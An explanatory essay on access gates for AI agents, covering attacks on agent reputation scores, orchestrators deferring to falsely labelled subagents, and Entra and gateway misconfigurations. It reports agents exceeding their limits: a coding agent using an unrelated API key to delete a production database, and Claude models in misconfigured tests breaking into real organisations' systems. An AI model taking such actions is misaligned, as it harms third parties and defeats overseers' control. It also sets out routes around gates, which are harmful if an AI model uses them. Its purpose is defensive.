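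Starting every new agent at the lowest level of access removes the advantage of escaping a bad record under a new identity, but it also restricts honest newcomers because of other people's misconduct. The alternative is to tie each agent's identity to an accountable owner and attach the record to the owner as well. If a developer's previous agent paid forged invoices, the developer's next agent then starts under supervision, whatever its name.

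This works well inside a company, which knows who its staff are. On an open marketplace, an operator can register a new firm as easily as a new agent. Even when owners are honest, a record that simply counts incidents would penalize large firms, because a firm with 2,000 agents will have more incidents than a firm with two.

In a Sybil attack, one controller uses many identities at once to get around limits that apply to each agent separately. If every agent may pay 500 dollars a day without supervision, ten agents under one controller can pay a supplier 490 dollars each, or 4,900 in total. The agents can also vouch for one another wherever agents' opinions affect a score.

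Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation system can fully prevent such attacks. A system is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on the pattern of ratings and interactions, not on who the participants are. Verifying owners breaks the symmetry, so unverified agents can't earn standing just by praising each other. The company can also add up payments by owner instead of by agent. Both measures depend on verifying owners, so an attacker with several convincing shell companies can still get past them.

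### Reputation borrowed from another task

The invoice agent handles so few foreign invoices that a separate record for them would take decades to build. Counting its domestic invoices as partial evidence would shorten the wait. Xia and Wang examine this kind of evidence sharing in a system that sends each task to the agent with the highest score for the skill involved.

With two skills, their score for an agent is

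$$\hat\tau = \frac{n_t\,o_t + \beta\, n_f\, o_f}{n_t + \beta\, n_f}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of cases of the target task on the agent's record, $o_t$ is its average result on them, and $n_f$ and $o_f$ are the same for a related task. The factor $\beta$ sets how much a related case counts. At $\beta = 0.1$, ten domestic invoices count as much as one foreign invoice.

Suppose an established agent has handled 19 of 20 foreign invoices correctly, and all 100 domestic ones. Its score for foreign invoices is $(19+10)/(20+10)$, or about 0.97. A newcomer has handled one domestic invoice correctly and no foreign ones. Its score is $0.1/0.1 = 1$, so the system sends the next foreign invoice to the newcomer.

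The newcomer wins because $\beta$ and the number of domestic bills cancel out when there is no direct evidence, so neither a smaller $\beta$ nor a cap on how much related evidence an agent may accumulate would change its score.

To test this on realistic data, Xia and Wang used the published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average result of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the best single agent, so keeping separate scores for each app had some value. They then added attackers that had good results in a note-taking app but no competence in the phone app, although these two skills are closely related among the honest agents (correlation 0.86).

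| Attacker's record | Did the system send it the phone tasks? |
|---|---|
| Perfect on 24 note tasks, no phone tasks | Yes |
| A fresh identity with 8 note tasks, no phone tasks | Yes |
| The same 24 note tasks split among several identities | Yes |
| Perfect on 24 note tasks, plus real phone tasks with failures | No |

In the successful attacks, the loss from choosing the wrong agent went from 0 to 0.94, where the maximum is 1. Xia and Wang call the last attacker a "sleeper", but unlike the patient thief described above, it has failures on its record from the start, and they lower its score. The experiment doesn't test an agent that does well at phone tasks until it chooses to misuse them.

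Most of the defences failed. One borrows evidence only between correlated skills, which protects against pointless borrowing in an honest group. It didn't help here because the note and phone skills are correlated. Another flags agents with perfect results on one skill and no results on the other. It identified the successful attackers without false alarms, but it has no effect unless somebody acts on the flags.

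The defence that worked was to refuse all borrowing for an agent with no direct record on the target task. This reduced the loss from attackers without phone records to zero. An attacker with a failed phone task can still borrow, because the system treats the failure as direct evidence. But the failure also counts against the attacker, and in the experiment it took 64 successful note tasks to outweigh one failure. With two or more failures, 64 were not enough.

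Attestation wouldn't have stopped these attacks. Xia and Wang point out that the attacker's record in the note-taking app is genuine, and that the mistake lies in how the system uses it. The attack can also mislead a company deciding whether separate scores are worth keeping. For the pair of skills Xia and Wang attacked, the benefit of separate scores was 0.19 in the honest data. When they counted the attacker among the candidates for best overall agent, the apparent benefit fell to −0.06.

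The experiments replayed recorded results on tasks that a program could check and tested attacks in detail on only one pair of skills, so 0.94 isn't an estimate of what would happen elsewhere. But the cancellation follows from the algebra and applies to any score built this way. A finance department would do better to require some direct evidence from foreign payments made under a clerk's supervision before it counts an agent's domestic record, even though this means a longer wait.

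### Labels that outweigh the evidence

A trusted name can also keep an agent in charge after evidence against it has emerged. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using systems where an orchestrator agent divides a job among subagents. Their benchmark has 1,890 tasks, and they collected 27,826 valid runs. In each task, one of four subagents has a risky goal and the other three serve the user. The benchmark can change the identity a subagent displays, such as its model family.

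In one run, a user asks for more disk space, and an installed cleaning tool turns out to delete every cache directory. A subagent falsely labelled as belonging to the orchestrator's model family gets permission to run the tool, while the subagent that really belongs to that family only inspects the tool. A third subagent checks the result after the deletion, and the task ends as a success.

When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72% of cases on average, with a range of 48% to 100% across the 16 combinations of model and software tested. Swapping the family labels made orchestrators nearly three times as likely to obtain the risky response. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer response determined the outcome in only 25% of tasks, although one was available in 84%.

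The 72% applies only to runs in which such a contradiction arose, so it isn't the rate of harm. The systems that ended with the least harm were often the ones that stuck with the risky subagent in these cases. A language model did the scoring, and its agreement with human experts on this measure was good but imperfect. In some of the paper's example pairs, the models change along with their labels, so those pairs can't isolate the effect of the label.

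At the company with the invoice agent, the label might be "approved by finance". Suppose a subagent with that label recommends paying an invoice, and an unlabelled one reports that the bank details don't match the supplier's. The orchestrator should check the details against the supplier's record, because the approval only concerns which subagent may make payments.

Verifying the labels may even make this worse. Attestation can stop one subagent from posing as another, but a correctly identified subagent can still be working from a poisoned document, and its verified label gives the orchestrator more reason to believe it.

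Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the identity cues from the orchestrator helped most consistently. Checking the evidence before acting helped only when the surrounding software passed enough of the subagents' findings back to the orchestrator. A company can hide the labels from the model but keep them at the decision point, which needs them to enforce permissions and log who did what. Hiding the labels doesn't make risky advice less persuasive, so a payment to new bank details should still wait until somebody has confirmed the details with the supplier.

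## How do gates fail through misconfiguration?

A gate can fail without anyone trying to cheat it. The approval register may be accurate, but the rule that checks it may admit agents the company wanted to keep out. An agent may also be able to reach the payment system by a route the gate doesn't cover.

### Three agents and two rules

Suppose the finance department has approved one invoice agent and rejected another. A colleague built a third last week, and nobody has reviewed it, so it has no label. An administrator could write the rule in two ways that sound much the same:

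| Agent | "Block if rejected" | "Block unless approved" |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Admitted | Admitted |
| Rejected | Blocked | Blocked |
| Unlabelled | Admitted | Blocked |

A gate set to "block if rejected" instead of "allow only if approved" admits agents that nobody has reviewed. If a company has approved 70 of its 100 agents, rejected 5 and never reviewed the other 25, the gate admits 95 of them. An administrator who tests it on one approved agent and one rejected agent won't notice the problem, because both rules give the same result for reviewed agents. "Block if rejected" also gives developers a reason not to ask for a review.

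"Block unless approved" follows the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies this principle to agents.

Microsoft notes that this rule also blocks miscategorized agents. These mistakes are easier to find because suppliers will ask why they haven't been paid, whereas nobody complains about an agent with too much access.

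Neither rule blocks access while its policy is in report-only mode, the initial setting in Microsoft's instructions. If the administrator forgets to switch the policy on, the unlabelled agent keeps getting tokens.

### Gaps in Entra's coverage

Entra issues tokens to agents by default, so without a policy all three agents get access. Even when the right policy is enabled, it does not cover some requests.

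The clearest case is an API key, a fixed secret that a program sends with each request. If the payment system accepts one, the agent doesn't need a token from Entra, and Microsoft confirms that Conditional Access policies then don't apply. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent at the company PocketOS ran into a credentials error in a test environment, found an API key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. A status check on an agent's account can't stop a request that relies only on such a key. The company with the invoice agent should therefore make its payment system refuse API keys, or keep them where no agent can read them.

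An administrator can also select a tool in a policy only if it is registered in Entra. If a developer builds a new payment tool and connects the agent to it directly, a policy for the old tool doesn't cover the new one. Conditional Access doesn't apply while a company uses security defaults, Microsoft's basic protections for companies without their own policies.

If the invoice agent has its own user account, that account needs a separate policy. A policy on the agent's blueprint covers only the agent identity. Entra doesn't currently support selecting these user accounts by group membership, so an administrator can't cover the account by adding it to a group.

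Separate policies can also set different risk thresholds. Microsoft's sample policy for agent identities blocks them only at high risk, while its sample for agents' user accounts also blocks medium risk. With both policies in place, if ID Protection rates both of the invoice agent's accounts as medium risk, the agent loses access to its mailbox but can still make payments. If no policy acts on risk, both accounts keep getting tokens.

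The gate may also fail to check the people who use the agent. If the agent's web address doesn't require an Entra login, anyone who finds it can give the agent instructions, and the agent will carry them out with its own permissions. The gate allows this because the agent itself is approved. Microsoft offers a check that searches the last 30 days of sign-ins for evidence that users reach each agent through Entra. If there is none, somebody has to inspect the agent's settings by hand. An agent that staff use only at the end of each quarter could fail this check even if its login works properly.

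A gate can also fail when somebody re-enables a disabled agent. A disabled agent can't get new tokens, but it keeps its group memberships and permissions, which work again as soon as it is re-enabled. Re-enabling a blueprint also restores the ability to create agents from it. Suppose the company disables the invoice agent in March for paying forged bills. In November, an administrator who doesn't know the history re-enables it to look at its settings, and the agent can make payments again without a new review. The company can prevent this by removing the agent's permissions and approval label when it disables the agent, so that an agent re-enabled by mistake fails the gate.

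### Inside the agent or in front of the tool

Where a company puts the check affects which mistakes let an agent bypass it. The company can put it in the agent's runtime, the program that runs the agent and passes the model's choices to its tools, or in a gateway, a separate server between the agent and the tools.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit puts its checks in the runtime, according to *Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit*, a blog post by PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway. The toolkit adds the checks to the software frameworks that developers use to build agents. A check there can examine what the agent seems to be trying to do before it acts, but it works only if the runtime calls it. If a developer rebuilds the invoice agent in another framework and forgets to add the check, the new version can make payments without being checked.

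Many agents also run in programs that a company can't modify, such as desktop assistants. These often call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. PolicyLayer argues that the toolkit can't govern such agents because there is nowhere to insert its checks. PolicyLayer has a commercial reason to stress this weakness, but any check that relies on the agent's runtime has the same weakness.

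A gate can also fail if a restart resets the spending total it checks. Suppose the agent's runtime keeps the running total for a daily limit of 500 dollars per supplier. The agent pays a supplier 490 dollars and crashes, and the total returns to zero when it restarts. It can then pay the same supplier another 490 dollars. A gateway that stores the total separately would block the second payment.

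A gateway works without the agent's cooperation, but it covers only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent can connect to the payment system directly, it can bypass the gateway's rules, so the payment system should accept requests only from the gateway. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a vendor's survey of IT and security leaders, 14% of organisations let agents connect to outside tools through MCP without restriction. Among those that use an approved list, only 49% have a team that regularly maintains and audits it.

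A gateway's rules can also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. PolicyLayer's sample rule limits a single charge to 500 dollars, written as 50000 because the tool counts in cents. If a company copies the rule to a payment tool that counts in dollars, the agent can make single payments of up to 50,000 dollars.

In Tallam's design, one component decides whether an action may proceed, and controls on the network, identity, machine and data each enforce their part of that decision. The action goes ahead only if every applicable control confirms it. A forgotten check in the runtime would then matter less, because the network control could still block the payment. Tallam argues for the design's safety properties but doesn't formally prove them, and has tested only the core of the decision component, not a complete system with working agents.

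Requiring every component to confirm also makes outages more common. If five components each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five work together only 99.5% of the time, so the agent could not act for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month.

### When the status service is down

If the decision point can't reach the approval register, a gate that fails open allows the payment request, and one that fails closed refuses it.

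Companies sometimes choose, without noticing, whether a gate fails open or closed. Suppose the decision point looks up an agent's label in the register and gets an empty result because the register is down. A "block if rejected" rule lets the payment through, because an empty result isn't a rejection, while a "block unless approved" rule stops it. The rule that admits unlabelled agents therefore also fails open.

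Whether it is better to fail open or fail closed can depend on why the register is down. By the earlier calculation, stopping the agent for an hour is worthwhile only if the chance that it is faulty is above about 5%. If the agent develops a serious fault about once a year, the chance of one in any given hour is about 0.01%, so failing open looks much better in an accidental outage. But an attacker who has taken over the agent may also be able to bring down the register, and an outage is then a sign that the agent may be compromised.

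A compromise is to use the agent's last known status for a short time. If the decision point accepts that status for 15 minutes and the agent makes a payment every five minutes, a faulty agent can make about three more payments, worth up to $1,500. After that, the agent could keep reading invoices and drafting payments, but a clerk would have to release the payments.

Entra does something similar for people. Microsoft says that during an outage, a backup service can renew the tokens of existing sessions but doesn't grant new ones. If the service can't check a condition such as group membership, it assumes by default that nothing has changed since the person's last access, so someone removed from the finance group during the outage could keep their access. Administrators can turn this default off for a particular policy, but Entra then blocks sign-ins that the policy covers until the outage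 ends. Microsoft warns that turning the default back on during an outage doesn't help, so administrators have to decide beforehand. Microsoft describes the service in terms of users' sessions, so agents' tokens may not get the same treatment.

Google had to reconsider this choice after an outage in June 2025. Its Service Control system handles authorisation, policy enforcement and usage quotas for all API requests, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes. On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), the faulty part of the code never ran during the gradual release because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. When such a change was made on 12 June, the code tried to use data that didn't exist and Service Control crashed repeatedly, causing errors for Google Cloud and Google Workspace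 customers.

Google decided to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that requests can continue when a check fails, according to a copy of its report published by Ventrata. This is sensible for a quota, because the worst result is usually that a customer exceeds its allowance for a while. If an approval check for payments failed open, a rejected agent could take money out of the company. A company should therefore decide separately for each check and each action whether a failure lets requests through or blocks them.

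### Rules that an agent can't satisfy

A gate can also block agents that should have access. The device check described earlier blocks cloud agents because they have no device, and Entra's network check also blocks them. The network check uses a program called the Global Secure Access client to report where an agent connects from, and Microsoft notes that cloud agents without it can't provide this information. If the invoice agent's user account has to pass the network check, the agent loses access to its mailbox, and its owner can't restore that access by repairing the agent.

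An administrator under pressure to get the bills paid might then exempt the agent from every policy, which would also remove the approval and risk checks. A safer fix would be to limit the network rule to agents running on managed machines and keep the other rules.

Over-blocking also encourages staff to bypass the gate. If the approved agent stops working at the end of the month, a clerk may let it use her own login, and Entra then stops checking the agent's approval.

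### How common these gaps are

Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Delinea sells software that checks agents' access at the moment they act, which is also what its report recommends. Its main findings on access were:

- 99.7% of organisations have a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may reach
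- about 51% check access against that policy in real time
- 42% have no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ends
- 76% of employees have at some time bypassed the required approval for using AI

The 76% figure concerns people who used AI tools without permission, not agents that got past a gate. It is still relevant because a gate can check only the agents that people connect to it. Removing access may also take more than one step. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some organisations can revoke a credential immediately but need more time to end a session already running.

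Delinea reports that 87% of IT leaders had an AI tool or agent reach sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Help Net Security describes these cases as "reported or suspected". According to Clubic, about three quarters of those leaders had confirmed theirs, which would put the confirmed share at about 65%.

Cequence Security's survey gives a lower figure for real-time checks, with only 34% of organisations evaluating an agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action. The two surveys asked different questions, and alarming results help both companies sell their products, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for companies in general. But both surveys suggest that a large share of companies check agents' permissions only in advance, if at all.

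Cequence Security also found that 94% of the leaders were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said they gave agents the minimum. If so many leaders are wrong about their own systems, surveys of leaders may also miss some of the gaps.

### A boundary that nobody had tested

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when two organisations each assume that a boundary is in place. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could break into simulated networks, using test environments provided by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the companies, the models did have access, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations.

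In one incident, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

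These tests had no compliance gate, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off the safeguards used in its public products. The tests are relevant to gates because their safety depended on isolation. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began, and monitoring the logs in real time, could each have helped prevent the incidents.

The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when it reviewed its past tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The two affected organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. Only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were involved, so someone who read 300 of them at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing one of the six. But trying to open an ordinary web page from one of the misconfigured machines would have revealed the problem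 immediately.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is its own judgement, and it was discussing an independent review with METR. The models' behaviour clearly mattered, since one model stopped when it realised its target was real and another carried on. But a company can't count on its agent to notice a missing boundary and stop.

### Four tests for a gate

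The company with the invoice agent can test its gate using a test agent and a dummy supplier account:

| Test | What to do | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled agent | Give the agent permission to use the payment system but no approval label, then have it request a payment | The gate refuses the payment |
| Expired audit | Give the agent an audit that expired yesterday and leave everything else in order | The gate refuses the payment |
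| Revoked token | Let the agent get a token, revoke it at 10:05, and retry the same token every minute | The payment system rejects the token within the delay that the company has agreed to accept |
| Unreachable status service | Cut the connection between the decision point and the approval register | Each action stops or continues as the company has decided |

Each test also needs a comparison run in which the register is working and an approved agent's payment should go through. Otherwise, a refusal may only mean that the payment system is down or the test agent lacks an ordinary permission. The tester should check the payment system's own records, because an error message doesn't prove that no payment took place.

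The company should repeat the tests for every route the agent could use, including its own identity, its user account, an API key and a direct connection that bypasses the gateway. The unlabelled agent may fail to get a token under its own identity but get one through a clerk's login.

Testing with an expired audit is likely to expose a problem in Entra, where the agent will still pass the gate unless a script removes its Finance_Approved label on time. The tester should run the actual script, because changing the label by hand tests only the policy.

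When testing a revoked token, the tester should record the time of the last successful payment. If the company has decided it can tolerate a five-minute delay and the token works for longer than that, the payment system needs to check the agent's status itself. The tester should also revoke a token halfway through a batch of payments, because the gate may refuse new jobs but let the current one finish.

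The tester should try a register that doesn't respond, one that responds after a minute, and one that returns an empty record, since the program may handle each differently. When the connection returns, the program should run a new check on any waiting payments. The company should rerun all four tests after every policy change and software update, because Google's faulty code caused no trouble for two weeks until a policy change triggered it.
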